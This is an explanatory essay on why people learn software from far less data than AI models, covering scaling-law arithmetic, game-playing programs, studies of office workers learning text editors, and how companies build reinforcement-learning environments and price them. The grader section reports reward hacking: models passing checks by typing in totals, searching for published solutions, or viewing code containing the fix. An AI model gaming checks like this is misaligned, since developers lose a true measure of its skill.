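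Infants also seem to have some very general knowledge early. Dubey and colleagues cite findings that babies as young as two months expect objects to move as connected wholes, long before they can quickly recognise particular things. Roughly, the earlier a kind of knowledge appears in infancy, the worse players did in the video game without it. Evolution may have supplied a few such assumptions, or a strong tendency to acquire them, and even a few could help learning a lot.

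Patel thinks evolution mainly found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error or success that learning tries to improve. He credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with arguing that the loss functions were the more important discovery. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval might direct children's attention to the experiences they learn most from. Some evidence comes from Atari games in which points are very rare. Programs given an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations have beaten the human benchmark, though with vastly more play than a person gets. Byrnes doubts that rewards explain most of the gap. He expects the main difference to be a learning method that nobody has yet discovered, in which the learner plans with its own model of the world.

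If evolution supplied learning rules and drives instead of knowledge, counting it as part of human learning does not narrow the gap between people and models. Those rules and drives would help explain why people learn from less data, and current models lack them.

Patel's second reply does not depend on the size of the genome. Even if pretraining only catches up with evolution, it is finished before a model starts learning a specific office skill. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language, yet developers still pay large numbers of experts to teach a pretrained model each new skill. This is the stronger reply because it compares an educated person with an already trained model. Its weakness is that developers usually want expert performance across a whole field, so they may buy more teaching than a model would need just to become competent.

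### How much data a larger model would save

Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has far more connections than a model has weights, so size alone might explain why people need so little data. Published scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of training data, allow a rough test of this.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token, and fitted this formula:

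L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, a and b from their results. The formula is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built using its findings.

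Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Suppose she adds 1% to N and takes 1% from D. The size term falls by about a% of itself, and the data term rises by about b% of itself. At the best split, called compute-optimal, the two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two terms together come to

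(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

Now give the model unlimited parameters. The size term vanishes, so the developer can cut the data to a smaller amount, D′, until the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the 2022 values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the saving is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5 times. Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the original data, because extra parameters don't reduce the data term. Patel gives the saving as about 10 times.

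If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times the size of a 5-trillion-parameter model, and the same formula gives a data saving of about 4.5 times. Counting a connection as one parameter is a crude assumption, but even if each counted as a million, the saving could not exceed 8.5 times, the formula's limit for an infinitely large brain.

Many models are not compute-optimal, however. The usual rule for compute-optimal training is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers deliberately go far above this to get a small model that is cheap to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the usual rule.

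For a model like this, the law implies a much larger saving. Take a compute-optimal model, divide its parameters by 10 and multiply its tokens by 10, so that the training cost stays the same. The size term is now (b/a) × 10^(a+b), or about 3.4, times the data term. Unlimited parameters would then save

(1 + 3.4)^(1/0.28) ≈ 200 times

This result is calculated from the published constants and extrapolates far beyond any model trained so far. It also depends on what stays fixed. If the data stays the same and the model is 100 times smaller than optimal, the result is about 300.

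Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the 2022 constants. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published values worse. They recovered 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their corrected exponents, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, give savings of 7.1 times for a compute-optimal model and about 160 times at 100 times the optimal ratio. A separate fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), with both exponents at 0.353, also gives 7.1 times for a compute-optimal model, so that result depends little on which published constants one uses.

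How much this narrows the gap between people and models depends on the model. Patel's frontier model of 5 trillion parameters would be near the compute-optimal rule if it had trained on 100 trillion tokens. Cutting that by a factor of 8.5 would leave about 12 trillion, still some 43,000 times as many as an adult has encountered. The smallest Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, close to 2,000 per parameter. Cutting that by a factor of 200 would leave 75 billion, about 275 times the adult's total. Much of the small model's apparent inefficiency comes from its developer's decision to use extra data to make a cheaper product.

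The larger saving is also less reliable. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinchilla law errs most when a model has far too much or far too little data for its size. Raising the sum of the size and data terms to a further power gave better predictions. The formula for the saving keeps its form, because equal loss still requires an equal sum, but a and b take new values. At the scale of frontier models, the compute-optimal ratios under the two laws also differ by a factor of 100. A model that looks optimal under one law could therefore look extremely unbalanced under the other, and the two savings differ only in how balanced the model is.

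Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from the corrected fit because those runs had unexpectedly high losses. The brain's ratio would be far lower still, at about two words heard for every million connections. If very large models trained on very little data do worse than the law predicts, the true saving from size is smaller than calculated.

Kim and colleagues tested this situation with only 200 million tokens, close to the number of words an adult has encountered, and as much computing power as they liked. With ordinary methods, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million because it fitted the training text too closely. After they greatly strengthened a penalty on large weights, bigger models kept improving. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched what the ordinary method would achieve with 2.1 times the data, and they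 estimate that a model of unlimited size would match 2.3 times. Combining the predictions of five such models raised the measured figure to 3.75 times, with an estimated limit of 5.2.

The experiment had a different starting point from the calculation above, since its ordinary method already used large models and repeated its data. But it supports the view that size and better training together reduce the data needed by several times, and it gives no sign of a reduction in the thousands. Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". This seems right for present designs that predict text, but these scaling laws describe one family of networks and cannot show how much a learner built differently would gain from size. Byrnes grants that size could in principle explain both human efficiency and the absence of AGI, but he rejects the idea because the brain differs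 from a very large language model in many other ways, including its ability to keep learning.

### Practice in imagination

A learner can also get more from each real attempt by working out what would have happened if it had acted differently. The game-playing program EfficientZero V2 does this, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well it performs with little experience.

The program converts each screen into a compact description and learns to predict how an action will change that description and what reward will follow. Before each move, it uses this learned model to simulate several actions a few steps ahead and picks the one that looks best. It then trains itself to prefer such moves. It also re-evaluates stored experience with its improved model, so it can keep learning from early mistakes.

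Wang and colleagues gave it 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, about two hours of play per game. It began each game without knowledge of what a ball or a ladder is. In the last column of the table, 0% is the score from random play and 100% is the human score.

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
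| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,558 | 19% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

The program beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11. Its average was 243%, which Wang and colleagues describe as superhuman, but Breakout and Demon Attack alone contribute more than 40% of the total. Without them the average would be about 150%. In nine games, the human score beat every program in the comparison. The method can also be uneven. In Freeway, the previous version of EfficientZero scored 21.8 and the new one scored zero.

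According to the LessWrong essay, the program mostly wins at games that need quick reactions and give frequent points, and mostly loses at games where a player has to explore a large space or wait a long time for a reward. A person's general knowledge should help most in the games the program loses, because it suggests what might be worth trying before any points arrive. So two hours can be enough for a neural network that starts from nothing, as long as the game provides plenty of feedback. This is strong evidence that neural networks don't always need millions of real attempts.

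Byrnes objects that the result leaves out simulated experience. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Even if all but a hundred of those games had taken place "in its head", he says, he would still want to count all 40 million. A person who replays yesterday's conversation is usually not attending to anything else, so for people imagined practice replaces real experience rather than adding to it. Another reader suggested that people might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible, but the exchange contains no measurement that would settle it.

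In tests on simulated robots, EfficientZero V2 examined 32 imagined states for every decision, so 100,000 real steps came with about 3.2 million imagined states, not counting its repeated training on old experience.

Whether imagined attempts count as samples depends on the purpose of the comparison. A firm that lets an agent practise on its live accounts will care about real mistakes, while imagined ones use only computing power. Someone who wants to infer how much computation human-like learning requires should count both real and imagined attempts, as Byrnes does. If sample efficiency is defined as it is for a new employee, who has a limited number of real attempts, imagined practice does improve it. But an Atari game is a small closed world that a program can learn to predict within two hours, and we cannot assume the same of an accounts department.

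### Which explanations survive

The corrections cannot simply be multiplied, because they come from different tasks and partly overlap. For example, a person's skill at imagining outcomes depends on their earlier experience.

| Explanation | Best evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier experience | Hiding familiar visual cues made players about 11 times slower | Yes, as a large part of the gap. It does not show how to give a machine the same advantage. |
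| Knowledge stored in the genome | Babies have some notion of objects at two months | Only for a few general assumptions, since the genome holds less than a gigabyte. |
| Learning rules and drives from evolution | Rewards for novelty help programs in games where points are rare | Plausibly, but as a description of what models lack, which leaves the gap in place. |
| Size | Unlimited parameters would save 7 to 8.5 times the data for a compute-optimal model, and perhaps 160 to 200 times for a small, heavily trained one | In part. It explains little for the largest models and possibly much more for small ones. |
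| Imagined practice | EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of 26 games after two hours | Yes, if only real attempts count, and so far in small, predictable worlds. |

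## How people learn a new program at work

Players were about eleven times slower at a video game when Dubey and colleagues hid its familiar cues, so people who get started quickly with unfamiliar software may also be relying mostly on what they already know. Experiments from the 1980s allow a more direct check, because researchers could still find adults who typed well but had never edited text on a computer, and could watch them learn a first program and then a second.

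In one study, temporary office workers with no computer experience learned their first program quickly, but they needed some training. Good (1981), in *An Ease of Use Evaluation of an Integrated Editor and Formatter*, reports on 21 of these workers who learned Etude, a text editor designed to be easy to use. Ninety percent of them could create and edit letters after less than two hours and twenty minutes of training.

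### What carries over to a second program

Singley and Anderson (1985), in *The transfer of text-editing skill*, taught some beginners one or two older text editors before a more modern one. Taatgen (2013) describes the experiment in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills*. The participants were students from a secretarial school, who worked three hours a day for six days. The older programs, ED and EDT, were line editors, which show one line of text at a time and change it through typed commands. The modern one, Emacs, was a screen editor, which shows a page of text and a movable cursor, like today's word processors. One group used Emacs on all six days. The others spent four days on one line editor, or two days on each, before switching to Emacs. Each day began with just enough instruction for the participants to make the six changes marked on each printed page.

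Students who started with ED needed 115 seconds per change on the first day and 44 on the third. Students who had spent two days on EDT needed 46 seconds when they first used ED, also on the third day. The share of the improvement that carried over was therefore

(115 − 46) ÷ (115 − 44) = 69 ÷ 71 ≈ 97%

Two days with a different program were almost as useful as two days with ED itself, and by the fourth day the small difference had disappeared.

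Three hours is enough time for about 94 changes at 115 seconds each, and three hours at 44 seconds each is enough for about 245. The students who used ED from the start therefore became 2.6 times as fast after at most about 340 changes.

Singley and Anderson separated typing from planning, and counted every pause of more than two seconds between keystrokes as planning. Most of the improvement was in planning. The students already typed well, and they learned how to decide what to do next. Much of that is the same in any editor, since the user has to read the next correction, find the right line and make the change.

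People can carry over some of what they learned even when the task changes. Taatgen also analyses an experiment by Elio (1986), in which people memorised a series of calculations for rating water pollution, solved 50 problems with it and then solved 50 more with a second series. They were fastest on the steps that had stayed the same. Practice on the first series also helped people whose calculations had all changed, presumably because they still had to read numbers off the same kind of screen and remember earlier results.

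### Counting the rules that are new

Psychologists often describe this kind of skill as a set of production rules, which are small if-then instructions. An Emacs user might have the rule "if I want to delete this line, press Control-K". According to Kieras and Bovair (1984), in *The Acquisition of Procedures From Text*, learning a procedure from written instructions must involve forming such rules from the text. Polson and Kieras used production rules in 1985 to predict how long people would take to learn a text editor. In its simplest form, the prediction is

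learning time = fixed time + (time per rule × number of new rules)

Rules the learner already knows from another program add no learning time. *A Guide to GOMS Model Usability* adapts the idea for software designers, who can write out each method as a list of statements and estimate learning time by counting them.

Suppose two editing programs have 100 rules each and share 80 of them. Someone who knows the first has only 20 rules to learn for the second. If each rule takes 30 seconds to learn, the second program takes 10 minutes instead of 50, a saving of 80%. If opening each program and looking around takes another 20 minutes, the times become 30 and 70 minutes, and the saving drops to 57%.

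*Transfer between text editors* (1987) reports a successful test of such predictions on two screen editors that differed only in whether the user first named the action or the text to apply it to. Counting shared rules works less well when the programs are less alike. The table compares the transfer in planning time that Singley and Anderson measured with two predictions, one from counting shared rules and one from a simulation by Taatgen that breaks each rule into smaller parts.

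| Part of the task | Switch | Measured | Counting shared rules | Smaller parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line | ED to EDT | 87% | 68% | 81% |
| Finding the line | EDT to ED | 91% | 75% | 90% |
| Finding the line | Line editor to Emacs | 61% | 39% | 66% |
| Making the change | ED to EDT | 105% | 90% | 90% |
| Making the change | EDT to ED | 99% | 85% | 92% |
| Making the change | Line editor to Emacs | 62% | 27% | 57% |

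(At 105%, the students who switched were slightly faster than those who had used EDT all along.)

Counting whole rules underestimated the transfer in every row, and for making a change in Emacs it predicted less than half the measured transfer. Taatgen attributes this to rules that are only partly new. Deleting a line takes Control-K in Emacs, a full stop and a "d" in ED, and a plain "d" in EDT. Someone who has mastered one of these editors already knows when to delete a line and how to check that it is the right one, so she only has to change the key in a rule she already knows. In the example with 100 rules, suppose that 15 of the 20 new rules differ from familiar ones only in this way, and that each of these takes a fifth of the usual time to learn. The learner then has the equivalent of 8 new rules to learn, which takes 4 minutes rather than 10.

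The simulation came closer to the results than the rule count in five rows and tied with it in the sixth, but Taatgen built it long after the results were known, and matching known results is easier than predicting them. The percentages for Emacs are also only approximate, because sessions had a fixed length and line editors were slower to use. Students coming from a line editor had therefore made fewer changes than those who had used Emacs from the start.

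People who know one program can still have some trouble learning another. *Transfer between word processing systems* (1986) looked at people moving from one word processor to another and attributes their reduced performance mainly to "syntactic" differences, meaning differences in how the user has to phrase commands. Long practice with one program may also make the skill harder to transfer. In Taatgen's simulation, the share of skill that carried over fell as training on the first editor went on, because general steps gradually merged into steps that worked only for that editor.

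### Finding out the rest during the work

A worker can often learn the rules she lacks from the program itself. Studies of people using unfamiliar menus found that they choose the control whose label is closest to the words of their task. Knowing the job helps them recognise the right label. The employee with the hotel bill looks for something like "new report", "receipt" or "tax" because she knows what an expense claim has to contain. Someone who did not know this could read every label on the screen and still not know which one to choose.

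Following labels has limits. *A Field Study of Exploratory Learning Strategies* (Rieman, 1996) describes experiments by Marita Franzke with people who knew their computer system well but were new to an application. They quickly found its basic functions, but a misleading label or a wrong idea of how the program worked could leave them badly stuck. Franzke (1995) also found that the quality of a label, the number of objects on the screen and the type of action required together affected how well people discovered and remembered a function. In another study Rieman describes, students worked out the main functions of a programmable toy truck without instructions, but they took a long time and often failed to understand the more sophisticated controls.

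Trying things out also makes sense only when mistakes do little harm. Early studies found that novices exploring a completely new system often made serious errors they could not recover from, even with a basic manual and tutorial. An undo command, a draft that nobody else sees and a warning before anything permanent happens all make exploration safer. For the same reason, Carroll proposed a "training wheels" word processor in *Minimalist Design for Active Users*, which would let beginners explore the basic functions without advanced ones getting in the way.

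To find out how people learn outside experiments, Rieman asked seven men and seven women to keep a diary for one ordinary working week. They included secretaries, scientists, financial analysts and computer scientists. They filled in a slip whenever they learned something new about their computer or other equipment, or tried and failed to solve a problem. Rieman went through the day's entries with each person every evening, and interviewed everyone afterwards.

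The volunteers widely accepted exploring a program to get a current task done, but they often needed a manual, a colleague or support staff to finish. They seldom explored without a task in mind, which most thought was inefficient. Fourteen volunteers reporting on themselves for a week cannot establish how common each habit is among office workers. The study is more useful for showing how people combine these methods, trying something first and looking for help when it fails.

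*Many paths to learning software* surveyed people about a wider range of learning methods, which they rated from 1 to 5. Experimenting came first at 4.37, followed by relying on features that work consistently throughout the software at 4.23. Asking co-workers scored 3.95, thinking about how similar programs work 3.87, and using the manual 3.79. The manual scored only a little lower than the other methods, which fits Rieman's finding that people still turn to it when they get stuck.

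People seem to dislike working through a manual before they start. Carroll writes that novices would rather solve problems they choose themselves than do rote drill. He therefore developed a "minimal manual", with brief instructions built around goals that a beginner would recognise. Rieman reports that this approach was very successful at getting new users started with complex systems.

Colleagues can explain how their company does things, which the employee usually can't learn from the program's labels or by exploring it. For example, she won't discover that her accounts department wants hotel tax on a separate line unless the program rejects the bill with a clear message. But people don't always learn from the help they get. In the survey, many said that support staff had solved their problem without explaining how, so they would presumably need to ask again next time.

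To practise a new program in advance, a worker has to guess which commands she will need. A program may have hundreds or thousands of commands, and any one person might never use most of them. If she learns during a real task, she finds out which few she needs and gets the work done at the same time. Finding time for classes would be a smaller problem. Rieman cites an estimate that an office worker in the 1990s faced a major software upgrade about every six months, and his own former office had required a day's training when it installed a new version of its word processor. At a day per upgrade, classes would take two days a year, which most employers could spare.

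### What people keep and what they never learn

The time a person takes over a task usually falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Psychologists call this the power law of practice and write it as

T(n) = T(1) × n^(−a)

Here T(n) is the time per task after n units of practice, and a is larger for someone who improves faster. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same proportion. If each day of the editing experiment counts as one unit, the fall from 115 seconds on the first day to 44 on the third gives a ≈ 0.87, so every doubling cuts the time by about 45%. The curve would then give 63 seconds on day 2, 34 on day 4 and 19 on day 8. Two measurements are too few to confirm that the times follow this curve, and typing speed would eventually stop them from falling. But the curve helps explain why people can learn a program while doing real work, since the slowest attempts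 are few and come at the beginning.

Taatgen's account of memory explains how one remark can immediately change what a person does. People can remember a fact after hearing it once, but they become fluent in a skill only slowly. At first, they recall an instruction and follow it step by step. With repetition, the steps merge until they no longer need to recall the instruction. The employee can therefore file the hotel tax correctly minutes after her colleague's explanation, long before doing so becomes a habit.

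The students in the editing experiment must have kept much of what they learned from one day to the next, because they reached 44 seconds by the third day. But they got a refresher each morning and never had to remember anything for weeks at a time. Filing a monthly expense report is a harder test of memory, although the screen helps, because a worker who has forgotten the exact steps may still recognise the right button.

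*Role of experience in editing* combined a survey of experienced text editor users with automatic records of what they did, and found that some never learned to use the program well, however long they worked with it. Time-saving methods, such as assigning common commands to single keys, were associated with a person's job and with experience of other editors. This makes sense if failure prompts people to look for help. Someone who fixes 40 misspelled names one at a time gets the right result and sees no sign that a single command could have done it. Rieman notes that Carroll and Rosson found most users willing and able to explore, though some did so much more boldly than others.

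People become adequate users of a program quickly, and many then improve little for years. Developers who want a model to use Excel as well as a specialist are aiming for a level of skill that most employees never reach, which may explain some of the extra training.

### When people do rehearse

Pilots and surgeons practise in simulators even though they are experienced adults who learn quickly in other settings. Mistakes in real flights or operations can kill people. The most dangerous situations are also rare, so a pilot cannot count on meeting enough engine fires in ordinary flights to learn how to handle one. Learning faster from each attempt would not remove either problem.

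Employers also train staff on ordinary software. In the 1980s, Rieman's office sent people to two days of classes before they could use its word processor, which had at most a few dozen features. It sent them for the extra day when the new version came out, and trained them again when the company changed its hardware supplier. A repair technician had also hidden a game on one of the office's diskettes and shown someone how to start it. One or two people worked out how to play during coffee breaks, and soon all the secretaries could play it without having taken a class.

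The story suggests that the managers overestimated how much teaching people needed. But a bad move in a game does no harm, while a wrong entry in a large business system can send out a false invoice or order unwanted stock. Other departments may build on the mistake before anyone notices it. A firm can therefore have good reason to pay for practice beforehand even when its employees learn fast. This weakens Patel's inference from what AI companies spend on specialised training to what they believe about how their models learn. Such spending is evidence of slow learning only where learning on the job would have been cheap and safe.

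Learning a whole job also takes much longer than learning to use its software. Many new employees need months to become fully productive. Neither the six-day editing experiment nor Rieman's one-week diaries can show how they spend that time, but much of it probably goes on learning the firm's customers, exceptions and unwritten rules, and who has to approve what. In a job that takes three months to learn, a new employee gets about 500 hours of work, with colleagues correcting her along the way. A fair test of a human-like learner would give a model a similar amount of practice and correction.

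Patel's claim that people need no training phase before they use a program is therefore too broad. People need little practice with a particular tool when they already know the work and have used similar tools, and when mistakes do little harm and help is nearby. The secretarial students had none of that experience on their first morning and took nearly two minutes to make each small correction. Two days later, those who switched to another line editor were almost as fast as the people who had used it all along. Their practice on the first editor had prepared them for the second. Developers who train models on copies of office software are partly hoping for the same effect.

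## How models are taught to use software

A pivot table is a spreadsheet feature that groups rows of data and adds them up, so that a list of 5,000 sales becomes a small table of revenue by region. An experienced spreadsheet user can learn to make one from a colleague in a few minutes. To teach a model the same skill, an AI company buys or builds a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks and graders, and has the model practise on it. The pivot table is one of the examples given by Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them for the research organisation Epoch AI.

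### From the order to the first attempt

The supplier first needs a version of the program that can run in many identical copies and be reset to the same starting point after each attempt, so it writes an imitation of Excel or packages an existing spreadsheet program. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes one way to connect a model to such a program. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) The model sends a command to click at a certain point or type some text, a layer of software carries it out, and the model receives the result. One imitation of Excel can be used for hundreds of tasks, but only if it behaves like the original. A researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to throw together buggy imitations that are useless for training.

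Specialists then write the tasks. For the pivot table, a finance professional might supply a sales file, an instruction to show revenue by region, and a finished table as the answer. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that this work now needs highly skilled people who spend months on it full time. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments, so it has a financial interest in this claim. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easy to hire but hard to supervise, partly because a contractor may use a language model to write the tasks.

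The grader is usually a program that compares the model's file with the answer. If it checks only the totals, the model can pass by calculating them some other way and typing them into empty cells. Training would then encourage typing in numbers rather than building pivot tables. Developers call this reward hacking, and the interviewees said resistance to it was the most important quality in an environment. A better grader might change one sale in the data and check that the total changes too. Suppliers rarely get the grader right the first time. In coding tasks, a model may search for a published solution, and at least one model has looked at a later version of the code that contained the fix.

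Before training, the developer tests its current model on the tasks. A task the model never passes may be too hard or contain a mistake, so a second person can check it by solving it without seeing the answer. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model falls short, supervised fine-tuning on recordings of experts making pivot tables can help, and even one good recording is usable. Successful attempts can later serve as training examples for the next model.

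### Eight attempts at one table

Most openly available models learn from their attempts through some version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), according to SemiAnalysis. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the sales task and passes twice. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each fail earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Training then calculates an advantage for each attempt, which sets how strongly to encourage or discourage it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula:

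advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are, and here it is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

Pass: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Fail: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely and the tokens in the six failing ones less likely. It also limits the size of each adjustment, so a few lucky attempts don't change the model too much.

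This calculation doesn't identify which clicks mattered. If the model opened the wrong menu but still passed, training encourages that mistake too. Over many groups, useless clicks should appear about as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, so their effects largely cancel. Choosing the right column appears mostly in successful attempts, so training makes it more likely.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the company has paid for eight attempts that leave the weights unchanged. Khatri and colleagues got better final results when they left such groups out of the calculation, and when they stopped using tasks that the model already passed at least 90% of the time.

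A single pass or fail also contains little information. For a model with success rate p, the average information in bits is at most

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a 25% success rate, a pass gives 2 bits of information because it is fairly surprising, and a fail gives 0.42, for an average of 0.81. At 1 in 64, a pass gives 6 bits, but 63 of every 64 attempts fail and give about 0.02 each, so the average falls to 0.12. The table also shows how often all the attempts in a group would have the same result, in which case the model would learn nothing from them.

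| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Groups of 8 that teach nothing | Groups of 64 that teach nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 0.12 bits | 88% | 37% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 10% | almost none |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1% | almost none |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 43% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 92% | 53% |

Large groups of attempts make hard tasks usable for training, which helps explain why the interviewees thought in terms of 64 or 128 attempts. A model that already succeeds 99% of the time, as in the last row, learns very little from most further attempts. This is a problem for office work, where an employer may want a model to get something right 999 times in 1,000.

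### Why so little information can still help

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compares reinforcement learning (RL) with pretraining. He estimates that each token still gives a model about 3 bits of new information late in pretraining. A 10,000-token attempt that ends in a pass or fail gives less than 0.0001 bits per token, at least 30,000 times less. For a million-token attempt, the difference is at least 3 million times. Millidge adds in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) that generating an attempt also takes much more computing time than reading the same amount of existing text.

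Ord warns that these figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn. Much of the information in pretraining is about details like the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while a pass or fail result is always about the task. Developers can also give partial credit, such as points for choosing the right columns even if the totals are wrong.

A few bits can be enough if the model already knows several ways to do a task and only has to favour the better ones. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence of this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 48,000 mathematics problems, then compared it with the original on 240 questions, which each model answered 16 times. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original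 model's 16 answers, and the original might have produced some of those strategies in a larger sample.

On this account, a model gets most of its skill with pivot tables from pretraining and expert examples, and its own attempts teach it to use that skill more reliably. The same study found that training on mathematics improved some other skills and worsened others, so practice on one kind of task may not help with another.

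### Ord's estimate of what more practice buys

Developers can improve a model's results by giving it more reinforcement learning before release or by letting it work longer on each question afterwards. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) compares the two methods using charts OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

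Giving o1, the first such model, 100 times as much computing per question raised its score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 4,000 times as much training, which Ord rounds to 10,000. A later chart supports Ord's figure, showing that scores for o1 and its successor, o3, rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

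Ord then compares this with pretraining, where computation grew about 100-fold with each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. Earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one such step by using more computation per question would take about 1,000 times as much. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, matching the gain that way would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning computation.

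Increasing reinforcement learning was still cheap at first because it made up so little of the total training cost. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises that to only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point and expected only another jump or two from cheap increases.

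In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied that a few points on OpenAI's charts are thin evidence, and that better methods can change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' method improved more than twice as fast as standard GRPO for each tenfold increase in computing, though at a much smaller scale than o1. They also found that doing one step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the estimated maximum pass rate from 52% to 61%. A larger model given a sixth as much reinforcement learning beat a smaller one. A slope measured on one company's early models may therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

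In the discussion under Ord's essay *How well does RL scale* (2025), one reader argued that reinforcement learning lets models do things they could not do before, however long they worked. Ord largely agreed, but replied that most of the benefit comes through longer chains of steps, which someone has to pay for at every use. Epoch AI accepts this but thinks the expense is temporary, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance has been falling very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

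Another reader pointed out a gap between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less informative than pretraining, its progress curve would start later but have the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if reinforcement learning became less informative as training went on. Longer attempts by improving models can cause this, and the reader thought this explained part of the effect. He guessed that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, rather than a million times as much.

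Ord's exact figure is therefore weak, but even this critic expects reinforcement learning to scale worse than pretraining. For one fixed set of tasks, the gains also run out. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve

share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

where C is the computation used, M is the amount that gives half the gain, and B was about 2 for their method. Using twice M gives 80% of the gain, and four times M gives 94%. The fits worked well for mathematics and code, but Cheng and colleagues found that how well such curves predict later progress depends on the training data and the skill tested.

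When a company adds a new skill to a model's training, such as making pivot tables, early practice may bring large gains. New tasks may therefore still be worth buying, even if more practice on old ones is no longer worth the money.

### What an order costs

Kourabi and Patel estimate that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and report that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack costs far more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000. Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, though a few complex software engineering tasks may cost $20,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

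Running the attempts can cost more than writing the task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate it as follows:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 per task

This was Mechanize's forecast in August 2025 for the following year. At the time, Mechanize put the typical attempt at 100,000 tokens, which brings the total down to $480. The forecast also used the price customers pay for a model's output, which may be higher than a company's own costs. At $1 an attempt instead of $7.50, the 320 attempts would cost $320. Erdil and colleagues conclude that companies should spend more on each task, since a bad task wastes expensive computing. They sell tasks and so would benefit, but the reasoning holds wherever computing costs that much.

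Suppose a company orders a faithful copy of a spreadsheet program with 500 tasks at $1,000 each, and accepts Mechanize's estimate for computing.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of the program | $300,000 |
| 500 tasks | $500,000 |
| Computing for 160,000 attempts | $1,200,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000, or $4,000 a task |

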